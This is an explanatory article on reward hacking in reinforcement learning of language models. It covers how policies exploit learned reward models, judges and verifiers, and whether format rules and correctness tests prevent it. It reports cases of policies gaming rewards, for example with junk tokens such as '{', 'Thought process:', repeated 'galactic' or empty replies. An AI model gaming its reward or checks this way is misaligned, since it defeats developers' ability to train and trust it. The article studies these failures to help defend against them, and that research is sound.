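# Hard checks alongside a learned reward: whether format rules and correctness tests reduce reward hacking

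## Learned rewards, reward hacking and the argument for hard checks

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to train a language model further after it has learned to predict text. The model writes outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. For many tasks nobody can write down the scoring rule, so developers train a second model to supply the scores. These learned rewards contain errors, and long training against them tends to produce bad outputs that score well, which researchers call reward hacking or gaming. One common defence is to add a hard check, a deterministic program that tests each output, for instance by comparing the answer to a maths problem with the known answer. Developers then withhold or limit the learned reward when an output fails the check.

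### How rewards change a model

Researchers call the model in training the policy, meaning a source of outputs with probabilities attached. In each training step the policy produces several outputs for a prompt, the reward scores them, and an update to the model's parameters shifts probability toward some outputs and away from others. A widely used procedure is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used for its reasoning model R1. GRPO compares the outputs for one prompt with each other. If r stands for the list of rewards in the group, output i receives the advantage

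Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

that is, its own reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and outputs with a negative one less so. For R1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), each training step used 32 questions with 16 outputs apiece.

In a smaller group of eight outputs, where two earn a reward of 1 and six earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success therefore gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If six of the eight had succeeded, each success would have got only about +0.6. A success therefore moves the policy further on a hard prompt than on an easy one.

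When all eight outputs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training. The division also removes the scale of the rewards, so rewards spread between 0 and 0.1 produce advantages as large as rewards spread in the same pattern between 0 and 10. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a resulting bias toward prompts on which nearly all outputs are right or nearly all are wrong. Some versions of GRPO omit the division for this reason.

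### Learned rewards and their errors

The best-established learned reward is the reward model, which is trained on pairs of outputs for the same prompt, each with a record of which output a person preferred. In the usual Bradley–Terry form, the model gives each output y a score r(y), and the probability that people prefer y to y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. The model therefore learns to give higher scores to features that were more common in the preferred outputs, whether or not they were the reason for the preference. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) lists length, sycophancy and a merely persuasive appearance of correctness among the known biases.

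*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tracked the effects of such biases over 200 steps of training. One policy was trained on short stories and another on replies by a mental-health counsellor, each with a reward model as the only reward. Both rewards kept rising, but quality on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell, from 58.9 to 54.8 for the stories and from 3.69 to 3.37 for the counselling. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and about 60% of the counselling replies opened with "Okay", which almost none had done at the start. A single story containing "galactic" may be perfectly good, and a reward model that scores outputs one at a time cannot detect that the word appears in nearly all the others.

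A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution rather than only the final answer. This helps locate errors in a long derivation, but it also gives the policy many more scores to exploit. *Stop Summation* (2025) found reward hacking in every maths run that relied on a PRM alone. Summing the step scores favoured preliminary thinking over solving the problem, and those runs collapsed at training step 25. Letting the worst step dominate the score delayed reward hacking until training step 270, when the policy began to give replies such as "Thank you." or empty ones. This happened because the PRM reads from left to right and scores each step without seeing what follows, so a harmless first step scores well even when it is also the last.

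How a policy exploits step scores depends heavily on how those scores enter the reward. In *ScalePRM* (2025), policies padded their solutions with extra steps when the average step score counted toward the reward, and shrank them to a single step under a different formula. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) reports repetitive text and a reward that rose as accuracy fell.

A language-model judge evaluates an output given the question and, often, a reference answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered that such judges can be fooled when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's outputs had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly openers like "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge was marking them correct. In tests on five sets of questions, large open models accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 60 to 90% of the time,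 and OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted bare punctuation in up to 35% of cases. Newer judges are better, but unevenly. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model that rejected nearly every junk string they tried but accepted a lone "{" on 85% of problems.

An error in a learned reward harms training only once the policy produces an output that triggers it. The reward then makes that output more common, so it earns still more reward. Lyu and colleagues propose that how strongly training reinforces a flaw depends on the rate at which the policy produces it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. To test this, they planted fourteen junk patterns in a small model at controlled rates and ran GRPO against seven judges. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take over was the one with the highest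 product. The judge's error rate alone predicted that pattern in only 6. Every case occurred on hard prompts, where an accepted junk output is often the only success in its group and carries about 2.6 times the advantage it would have on easy prompts.

Planting the patterns was necessary because the small model had produced them only 19 times in 174,760 outputs on its own, and control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows which flaw training amplifies, but provides little evidence of how often this happens without planting.

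*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, from the proxy that training optimises. It defines reward hacking as optimisation that shifts probability toward outputs that score higher on the proxy but lower on the true objective. The reward curve looks the same in healthy and hacked runs, so the usual sign of hacking in experiments is an independent measure of quality that stagnates or falls while the reward keeps rising.

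### A collapse in numbers

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) report an unusually clear case of reward hacking in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. They propose a combined reward called HERO, and for comparison they also trained policies on a maths reward model's score alone. One set of training problems had answers that could take many forms and were hard to verify, and an automatic checker had rejected the solutions sampled for them. On these problems, the mean reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps and passed 40 by step 150. Accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 maths problems with known answers, fell from about 0.75 at step 50 to below 0.2 by step 100 and effectively zero by step 150.

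The same reward model did not cause this damage on problems whose answers a program could easily check. The reward grew more slowly on those problems, and accuracy rose to about 0.8 by step 120 and stayed there. On a mixture of the two kinds, accuracy first reached about 0.8, then fell to nearly zero between steps 100 and 150 while the reward kept rising past 35. Tao and colleagues point out that the reward model had itself been trained on problems with checkable answers. On the hard-to-check problems, it was scoring material unlike its training data, and its errors were apparently large and easy to find.

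The paper's main results don't show this collapse. The results table reports 79.6% on MATH500 for reward-model training on the hard-to-verify problems, presumably from a version of the model saved before the collapse. Stopping training early offers some defence, but it requires an independent measure to show when to stop, and it gives up any gains longer training might have brought.

Drawing on similar experience, DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards to train R1 on mathematics, coding and logic, reasoning that learned rewards are susceptible to hacking in large-scale training and that retraining them takes substantial resources. It kept reward models for general helpfulness and safety, where no rule was available, and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. *DeepSeek-R1* shows the risk in a run with the helpfulness reward model, where the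 reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell.

### What counts as a hard check

A hard check is a deterministic rule that a program runs on an output to return pass or fail. It may test the output's form, run code against a suite of tests, or compare a final answer with a known one. Hard checks can be wrong too, either by passing a bad output (a false positive) or by failing a good one (a false negative). Unlike a learned reward, a hard check applies a rule that somebody wrote, so a person can read the rule and see what it leaves out.

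A learned verifier is a language model that judges only whether an answer is correct, and it makes the same kinds of errors as other language-model judges. It can be confused with a hard check because it also returns a yes or a no, often works from the same reference answer, and researchers call both "verifiable rewards". Zhao and colleagues found that one purpose-built verifier accepted a single blank space as the correct answer to 66.8% of the problems in a standard maths set. A program that parses the answer and compares it with the reference would reject the blank space.

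Another common defence is to penalise the policy for drifting away from the starting model. Training then maximises the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger β makes the penalty stronger. The penalty applies to strange outputs whether they are good or bad. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it limits the damage a faulty reward can do but does not correct the reward.

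The evidence for the penalty is also mixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that it raised the learned score for a given amount of drift but did not measurably improve the score that stood in for the truth. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are not vanishingly rare, some policies can earn unlimited reward under the penalty and be no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured did not seem to have heavy-tailed errors. Many recent large training runs omit the penalty, and Tao and colleagues list a weight of zero for it in their settings for the smaller of their two models.

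A developer can instead use the check as a filter, training on the learned reward alone and then discarding any of the finished model's outputs that fail. The filter may use the same program as a hard check in training, but it doesn't change the policy's probabilities. It would discard nearly all the outputs of the collapsed model described above. A check inside the reward acts during training by changing the advantages, which determine which outputs become more common.

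### Four conditions for the defence

The simplest way to use a hard check is a gate, a rule that lets the learned reward count only when the check's result meets a stated condition, usually a pass. The product that Lyu and colleagues use for a judge's flaws then gains a third factor. The pull of an exploit becomes the rate at which the policy produces it, times the rate at which the learned reward favours it, times the rate at which it passes the check. If that last factor is close to zero, the exploit earns next to nothing, however badly the learned reward misjudges it. This is the core of the argument for hard checks, and it depends on four conditions:

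1. The outputs that exploit the learned reward mostly fail the check.
2. The check is hard to pass without doing the task.
3. The rule that combines the two scores never makes a failing output the better choice.
4. Whatever the policy can still exploit among passing outputs does little harm.

If exploits pass a hard check, training runs much as it would on the learned reward alone. For example, a rule that a story must have at least 500 words does nothing about galactic stories, which can be any length. The high pass rate might then falsely reassure people. Partial coverage has a similar weakness, because a check that blocks the most rewarding exploit leaves the next one in place, and that exploit no longer competes with a more rewarding one.

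If a policy can pass a check without doing the task, the check becomes another faulty reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a deliberately simple case in which the right answer has twelve digits but the program compares only the last two, so a wrong answer with the right ending earns as much as a correct one. Tests of computer code can have the same flaw on a larger scale, because a program can pass them without solving the underlying problem. The gate then does harm by giving the learned reward to outputs that exploit the check and withholding it from genuine attempts that fail.

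A good check may not help if it is combined badly with the learned reward. Suppose a developer adds one point for a correct answer to a learned score that can pass 40, as in the collapse above. A wrong answer scoring 40 still beats a right answer scoring 12, so the check has almost no effect. A gate that gives failing outputs a flat zero can also backfire. Bradley–Terry training fixes only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and a decent output may well score −3, which is worse than failing. HERO avoids both problems by confining passing and failing outputs to separate ranges of reward. But GRPO compares outputs only within the group sampled for a prompt. If the whole group fails the check, a rule that still ranks failures by the learned reward will reinforce the highest-scoring failure, and dividing by the standard deviation will enlarge even a tiny lead. A gate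 that gives all failures the same reward avoids this, but the model then learns nothing from that prompt.

The remaining condition concerns outputs that pass the check. The learned reward still decides which of these training favours, and it makes the same errors as before. How much this matters depends on what a pass guarantees. If it guarantees a correct answer, the remaining exploits may be limited to padded explanations and a tiresome style. If it guarantees only that a counsellor's reply is under 200 words, nearly everything that makes the reply good or bad is still open to gaming. The pressure to exploit the learned reward also grows as the policy gets better at passing. Early on, most groups contain both passes and failures, and with a suitable combination rule the difference between them accounts for most of the advantages. Once the policy passes nearly every time, the check rarely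 distinguishes between outputs, and the learned reward supplies almost all of the remaining signal.

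## Format and validity rules

The simplest hard checks cover only the form of an output. A format rule tests for a required layout, such as an answer between two tags. A validity rule tests whether the output meets the basic requirements for its type, such as whether a program compiles. Because neither uses a known answer, developers can apply them to almost any task, but a pass is only weak evidence that the output is good.

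### What each rule excludes

Developers often instruct a reasoning model to write its working between one pair of tags and its final answer between another. A program can then check that the tags are present and in order. The check rejects outputs with no working and outputs whose answer a grading program cannot find. If the rule allows only one answer, the check also rejects outputs that hedge by listing several.

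A model finishes an output by producing a special end-of-text token. If the output reaches the maximum length first, the software cuts it off, often mid-sentence. A rule that requires the token excludes these truncated outputs.

Length caps exclude padding, which many learned rewards favour. But a low reward for a truncated output discourages everything in it, including any correct reasoning before the cut. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes two gentler treatments from DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO. One leaves truncated outputs out of the update altogether, which protects the reasoning but also removes any pressure to finish. The other replaces the reward r with

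r − λ · max(0, (L − L_safe) / (L_max − L_safe))

where L is the output's length, L_max is the maximum length and λ is the largest possible penalty. Outputs shorter than L_safe lose nothing, and the penalty grows steadily from there.

Repetition checks reject outputs that repeat the same phrase until they reach the length limit. Language checks reject reasoning that switches from one language to another. DeepSeek used a graded version of the language check when training R1, in which the reward rose with the share of words in the target language.

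For code, the weakest test is whether the text parses, meaning it follows the programming language's grammar. A stronger test is whether it compiles into a program that can run. For a web page, the test is whether a browser can render it. These rules exclude text that merely resembles code, but a program that does nothing or a blank page can still pass.

Bad outputs can pass many of these rules at once. In the *Stop Summation* experiments, a PRM rewarded the reply "Thank you.", which ends properly, keeps to one language and repeats nothing. A rule requiring tags would exclude this reply only until the policy began to put it inside tags.

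### Fixed scores for unfinished text

Rules about how outputs end go back to early work on training language models from human preferences. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019) trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue stories and summarise articles, using a reward model that learned from people's choices among four outputs. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which reproduces a later OpenAI project on summarisation, traces a common ending rule to the 2019 paper.

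According to the reproduction, the policy always generates a fixed number of tokens, the software discards whatever follows the first end-of-text token, and the reward model scores the rest. An output with no end-of-text token receives a score of −1 regardless of its content. The paper's evidence that the later OpenAI project used this rule is that the project's released model always wrote summaries that ended properly and within the limit.

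The ending rule encourages short outputs, but its more basic purpose is to keep the learned reward away from inputs it can't score reliably, which is useful even before the policy starts gaming the reward. Training adjusts the reward model's score only at the end-of-text token, so its scores at other positions are meaningless. In one example from the reproduction, the reward model gave 0.65 at the end of a summary and scores as low as −7.04 at earlier positions. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, frequent truncation also gives the reward model inputs unlike its training data, where its scores become unpredictable.

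A fixed score of −1 may not be low enough to discourage unfinished summaries. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward so that the starting model's outputs had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so −1 is only one standard deviation below the mean. In the 2024 reproduction, the lowest reward-model scores averaged between −3.0 and −5.5, depending on the model's size. A finished summary that scored −3 would therefore have received a lower reward than an unfinished one.

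*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sets the score for truncated outputs much lower, for example at −10. That makes an unfinished output the worst choice in nearly every case, but under GRPO the policy would learn very little from a group containing one except to finish its outputs. Suppose seven outputs in a group score between 0 and 1 and an eighth gets −10. The standard deviation is then about 3.5, so a one-point difference in score between two finished outputs becomes a difference of only about 0.3 in their advantages.

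### Web pages that must render

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a validity rule when training models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to write code for web pages. A browser in a sealed environment loaded each page and took three screenshots about a second apart. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that can process images, then scored the page from the prompt, the code and the screenshots. The reward was zero if any required screenshot was invalid because the page failed to render or timed out. Outputs over 12,000 tokens also lost a growing share of the reward, reaching all of it at 14,000.

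The rule targets a weakness in the judge. Because the judge works from the code as well as the screenshots, it might give a high score to code that looks plausible but does not run.

At the start of training, only about 40% of pages rendered, so the zero-reward rule made rewards sparse. DAPO samples again when every output in a group earns zero, but Li and colleagues tried to make such groups rarer by telling the model in every prompt to write executable code suitable for a browser. By the end of training, about 80% of pages rendered. Li and colleagues credit the instruction and the zero-reward rule together, but report no run that separates their effects.

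The paper does report how quality changed as each part of the method was added. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored pages from 0 to 100 on a benchmark of 300 tasks. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 21.59. Training on the judge's score alone raised this to 24.89, and adding the render rule raised it to 25.84. Also requiring each revised page to score higher than every earlier version before it was accepted raised it to 27.88. The learned reward contributed 3.3 points and the render rule about one. The paper doesn't report the spread across its three runs, so the one-point gain is uncertain.

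Li and colleagues attribute that point to preventing reward hacking, but the benchmark also gives zero to any page without a valid screenshot. A policy whose pages rendered more often would score higher even if its working pages were no better. Comparing only the pages that rendered would give a clearer answer.

The paper's other results give weak evidence of reward hacking without the rule. A simpler baseline in the main results appears to be the judge-only run, since both score 24.89. On a set of web tasks with unit tests, its pass rate fell from 65.00% before training to 63.25% after, even though its visual score rose. But the drop is small, and the corresponding Llama policy improved on both measures.

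### Three policies that scored zero

In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that a format rule would have caught. They trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of maths, coding, translation and conversation. The three policies whose only reward was a single reward model all scored 0.00 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems on which the original model had scored 31.99. The instructions required four hash signs before each GSM8K answer and a LaTeX box around each answer on a harder set of problems, but the trained policies used the box for both.

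Feng and colleagues call this "format hacking", but the policies could evidently still do mathematics. On the harder set, their scores rose from 19.80 to between 35.80 and 72.60. A policy trained with an exact-match reward for maths reached 95.30 on GSM8K, and one trained on GPT-5's judgements reached 91.96. Such large gains from a short training run suggest that the original model was also losing many marks because of the format.

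This was gaming if the reward models scored a boxed answer higher than the same answer after hash signs, because training would then have exploited an error in the reward. If they scored both alike, the policies settled on one format because nothing in the reward enforced the instruction. The paper does not report this comparison, so "unenforced instruction" is the safer description. The failure still matters to anyone whose software relies on the hash signs, and a check for them during training would have exposed it quickly.

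The results for Llama-3.1-8B are harder to explain. Its GSM8K score fell from 60.50 to between 1.21 and 16.15 with the same three reward models, but it also fell to 42.38 with the exact-match reward. Enforcing the format was evidently not enough to protect performance in that mixture of tasks.

### Penalties for skipped reasoning

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, applied format penalties to two habits that earlier researchers had seen in models answering medical questions: stating the answer where the reasoning should be, and writing the reasoning outside the required tags. The main reward compared a multiple-choice answer with the known one and gave 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 when both were wrong. Because the study paired format rules with this correctness check instead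 of a learned reward, its results may not carry over to learned rewards.

One penalty applied when too many words came before the reasoning tag, and the other when the reasoning was too similar to phrases such as "the correct answer is". A trained model measured that similarity, so only the word count is strictly a hard check.

Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 exam questions, then tested the models on 200 questions from the same source and 200 from another. The table shows how often the models' answers broke the format rules.

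| Model and test questions | Original model | Trained without penalties | Trained with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, same source | 60% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, other source | 57% | 45% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, same source | 3% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, other source | 30% | 32% | 36% |

The penalties seem to have worked well for Qwen. For Llama, the improvement on familiar questions was only about ten answers out of 200, and on questions from the other source, violations rose and accuracy fell from 20% to 15%. In a separate comparison at several penalty thresholds, 2% of answers had violations with the penalties and 13% without them. Nearly all of the 13% had too much text before the reasoning tag. Premature answers made up 1% at most, so the similarity penalty had little to correct.

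The larger problem is that the study counts violations with the same detectors that set the penalties. A fall in the count shows that the policy learned to avoid triggering the detectors, but it may have done so by reasoning more fully or just by changing its wording. In a survey of 15 people, participants chose the penalised Llama policy's answers more than five times as often as the original model's. But the penalised policy had also received other training, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the penalties from the effect of that training.

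### How a format bonus becomes the target

Many developers add points for good format to the main reward. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this with a 14-billion-parameter model in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*. A program gave the main reward on some prompts, and a language-model judge gave it on others.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, derive what such a bonus does when the main reward is a correctness check. Suppose an output earns α for a correct answer, β for a wrong answer in the right format, and γ for anything else. The update to the model's reasoning is then the sum of two pulls. One favours reasoning that leads to correct answers, with weight

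(α − β) × P(correct)

and the other favours reasoning that leads to well-formed answers, with weight

(β − γ) × P(format)

where P(correct) and P(format) are the policy's current chances of success on that problem.

For example, suppose α = 1, β = 0.1 and γ = 0, and the policy gets the format right 80% of the time. Format then has a weight of 0.08. Correctness has a weight of 0.45 on a problem that the policy solves in half of its attempts, but only 0.009 on one that it solves once in a hundred attempts. On the harder problem, format therefore has about nine times the weight of correctness. A quick guess inside the right tags earns the format bonus more reliably than a long attempt that may run out of space. This incentive to guess fades once nearly every attempt has the right format, because format then no longer distinguishes between attempts.

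GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight answers in a group are wrong but six are well formed, each well-formed answer gets an advantage of about +0.6 and each malformed one about −1.7, whether the format bonus is 0.1 or 1.

Zhou and colleagues point out that making the reward for well-formed wrong answers negative does not fix the problem by itself, because only the differences α − β and β − γ affect training. For the same reason, a bonus of 0.1 for passing and a penalty of 0.1 for failing are equivalent under GRPO.

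A policy can also avoid the situation that triggers a penalty. In the web-design project, the policy could ask for feedback on a page and then revise it. At first, Li and colleagues subtracted reward when a revision was worse than the previous version. The policy learned to revise less often instead of making better revisions. Li and colleagues then replaced the penalty with the rule that accepts only improvements.

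Unlike a bonus, a precondition gives a well-formed wrong answer no more reward than a malformed one. In the notation above, β equals γ, so the policy has no incentive to follow the format for its own sake. It still learns the format, but only because correct answers require it. The reward is sparser on hard problems, where a bonus would at least have given the policy something to learn. When the main reward is learned, a precondition becomes a gate, and a well-formed bad output earns whatever the learned reward gives it. Some incentive to follow the format then remains, and its strength depends on how far that score is above the score for failing the format check.

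### Which conditions a format rule can meet

A format rule can reliably meet only one of the four conditions for the defence, which is that a failing output never scores higher than a passing one, and only if the developer sets the failure score low enough. ReLook meets this condition because its judge's scores run from 0 to 1 and a page that does not render gets 0. A rule that gives unfinished outputs −1 does not meet it if finished outputs can score −3.

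A format rule can stop a policy from exploiting the learned reward with malformed output, such as truncated text or broken web pages. It has no effect on well-formed exploits, such as the "galactic" stories.

Format rules are also easy to pass without doing the task. In a stress test on open-ended safety prompts, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge with a pattern match for refusal phrases such as "I am sorry". Under ordinary GRPO the reward rose almost to its maximum, but a separate judge found that the policy had not learned to respond safely. Checks that code compiles or a page renders are harder to pass than a phrase match, but trivial programs and blank pages still pass them.

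A format rule also does not limit the harm that passing outputs can do, because only the learned reward scores their content. The rule may be more useful for making a stronger check possible. When the answer has to appear in a fixed place, a program can find it and compare it with the right one.

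## Correctness tests and matching against known answers

A correctness test compares the output with something the developer already knows, such as the answer to a maths problem or the results a program should produce. It is much harder than a format rule to pass without doing the task, but it works only where there are known answers or results to compare against.

### How an answer matcher works

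A matcher for maths answers first extracts the final answer, usually from a LaTeX box or from the text after a marker such as "Final answer:". It then normalises the answer by removing spaces, dollar signs and other formatting that does not affect its meaning, and compares the result with the reference. A simple matcher compares the two as strings, so it rejects 2/4 when the reference is 1/2. A symbolic matcher parses both into mathematical expressions and uses an algebra program to test whether they are equal, for instance by checking that their difference simplifies to zero.

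A matcher that extracts answers carelessly can accept most wrong outputs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, wrote deliberately faulty checkers and fed them outputs chosen to expose the faults. A matcher that took the first number anywhere in the output as the answer accepted 100 of 120 wrong outputs. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the rest. Ray also tested Math-Verify, a popular open-source matcher from Hugging Face, which accepted all ten outputs that mentioned the right number in passing but never marked it as the final answer.

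*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests the comparison step without human labels. It rewrites reference answers in forms that are certain to be equivalent, so every rejection is an error. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, four matcher configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites, and two configurations of one library disagreed on half of them. The audit also found a matcher that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. A tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have this effect, which would be harmless for measurements but wrong for counting problems.

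A matcher checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess or a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning also passes. The reference answer may also be wrong.

### How a test suite scores code

For code, the checking program runs the output on a set of test inputs in a sealed environment, with a time limit, and compares the results with the expected ones. The developer must then combine the test results into one reward. An all-or-nothing rule gives 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, while a fractional rule gives the share of tests passed.

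Suppose the task is to sort a list, and eight of the ten test lists are already sorted. A program that returns its input unchanged gets a reward of 0.8 under the fractional rule and 0 under the all-or-nothing rule. The fractional rule lets GRPO compare outputs when none in a group passes every test, but it also rewards programs that handle only the easy cases. Strictly, only the all-or-nothing rule is a hard check, because the fractional rule returns a score rather than pass or fail.

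Test suites tend to accept some incorrect programs because no suite covers every input. Gupta and Joshi report that models' measured success rates on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, fell by up to 19 to 29% when its tests were expanded 80-fold. In a small trial by Ray, a checker that ran only the visible tests and counted printed text as a result accepted all 16 incorrect programs. A checker with hidden tests rejected all 16 and accepted the four correct ones.

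Adding tests can cause a suite to reject correct programs. For another set of Python problems, Gupta and Joshi note that only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed a longer suite were wrong. An audit of tests that language models wrote to repair weak suites found that 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution.

### Precision, recall and false positive rate

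A checker's precision is the share of its accepted answers that are right. Its recall is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

Suppose a policy writes 100 answers, 40 right and 60 wrong, and the checker accepts 30 of the right ones and 3 of the wrong ones. The checker's precision is 30/33, or 91%, its recall is 30/40, or 75%, and its false positive rate is 3/60, or 5%.

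A checker's precision depends on how hard the problems are. If only 4 of the 100 answers are right, the same checker accepts about 3 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so its precision falls to 38%. A checker that looks precise on a benchmark may therefore give most of its rewards to wrong answers on hard prompts.

The effect on training also depends on whether the errors are random. If they are, the useful signal is proportional to the difference between recall and the false positive rate, and this difference is 0.70 in the first example. Gupta and Joshi report, from theory and experiments, that training slows as the difference shrinks and stops when it reaches zero. When the difference is negative, training makes the policy worse. False positives did somewhat more harm than false negatives when the difference was the same. In one code experiment with a difference of 0.3, the policy scored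 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

Real checkers' errors usually follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi conclude that, as with the judges' flaws described earlier, whether the policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. False negatives that follow a pattern can also distort behaviour. In one experiment they describe, a policy began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English.

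### Checkers compared on hard-to-verify problems

Tao and colleagues compared several checkers while developing HERO, their combined reward. They gave 250 maths problems, many with answers in awkward formats, to three language models and collected one response per problem from each, 750 in total. The first two matchers in the table come from verl, an open-source training library. The third is the Math-Verify library used directly. General-verifier is a learned verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. The last four rows treat a maths reward model as a checker that accepts any response scoring at or above a threshold.

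| Checker | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| math_reward (verl) | 10.1% | 97.5% | 0.3% |
| math_verify (verl) | 68.4% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 96.1% | 1.6% |
| General-verifier | 49.5% | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 67.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 72.7% | 33.5% |
| Reward model, threshold 5 | 73.8% | 76.6% | 23.9% |
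| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 78.5% | 18.1% |

These figures imply that about 387 of the 750 responses were right. The strictest matcher, math_reward, accepted about 39 right responses and one wrong one. Verl's version of math_verify accepted about 265 right responses and no wrong ones. The reward model at its lowest threshold accepted about 355 right responses, but also about 168 wrong ones.

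Raising the threshold does not make the reward model a good checker. At a threshold of 7, it rejects more right answers than verl's math_verify and still accepts nearly a fifth of the wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which the same reward model accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. But that study made its wrong answers by corrupting right ones, so its results may not carry over to a policy in training, which produces its own kinds of error.

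Small implementation details explain much of the difference between the matchers. In one example from Tao and colleagues, a response gave the right ten integers in two boxes and in a different order from the reference. Verl's math_verify accepted it, while the other two matchers rejected it. OpenAI's o3, which Tao and colleagues tried as a judge on a few examples, accepted all the reordered and reformatted answers, but it also accepted an incomplete list of solutions.

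### A learned verifier that failed during training

The comparison above uses a fixed set of responses, but a policy in training changes its outputs in response to the checker. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied both situations in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They first collected 8,000 answers to problems from four maths datasets and used GPT-4o to label which ones matched the reference answer. On a sample, its labels agreed closely with human annotators' labels.

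Three rule-based matchers had a precision of about 99% or higher on answers from a strong open model. Their recall ranged from 78% to 95%, depending on the matcher and dataset, but was only 35% to 58% on general science questions. One matcher rejected 45° because the reference answer was π/4. Recall was lower for stronger models because they solved more of the problems whose answers the rules could not match. A matcher that works well early in a project may therefore hold back a better policy later.

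Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier to recover these lost answers. Its learned verifier examines only the answers that the rule-based matcher rejects. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on a maths dataset called DeepScaleR and measured its average score on six maths benchmarks. The model scored 41.0 before training, and its best saved version reached 55.0 with the matcher alone and 57.3 with a hybrid that used an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as the verifier.

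Huang and colleagues tried to improve on this by fine-tuning the small model on about 20,000 examples of correct judgements. On answers that the matcher had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier peaked at only 55.6 and then collapsed.

To find out why, they graded outputs from each saved version of the policy with GPT-4o as an independent "oracle". For about 450 iterations, the fine-tuned verifier's reward stayed close to the oracle's. Then the verifier's reward surged while the oracle's fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with a long string of meaningless text. In one case, the reference answer was 0.3 and the policy answered "{". In its written reasoning, the verifier treated this as the set {0.3}, equated a set containing one number with the number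 itself, and accepted the answer.

The rule-based matcher's reward stayed close to the oracle's throughout, so the policy trained with it gained real accuracy without exploiting the check. The fine-tuned verifier also failed on two other datasets. On general science questions, the policy trained with the verifier scored 35.9, slightly below its starting score of 36.4, while training with the matcher alone raised the score to 41.4.

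A higher score on fixed answers therefore did not make the verifier safer to train against. Huang and colleagues gave the verifiers 13 kinds of junk answer to 471 problems. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 18.8% on average, compared with 12.3% for the original model. But the original model also accepted lone symbols 23.6% of the time, and the policy trained with it did not exploit this. They suggest that their policies were too weak to find the flaw. The result may also be partly due to chance, because they trained with the original model on only one dataset.

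xVerify, a different type of learned verifier, did much better. It returns a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, so a junk answer has less opportunity to mislead it. Its larger version accepted 0.4% of the junk answers. With this version in the hybrid, the reported gap between the training reward and the oracle's reward stayed below 0.004 over 550 training steps. This is encouraging, but it comes from one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter policy.

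### Errors that a hybrid lets back in

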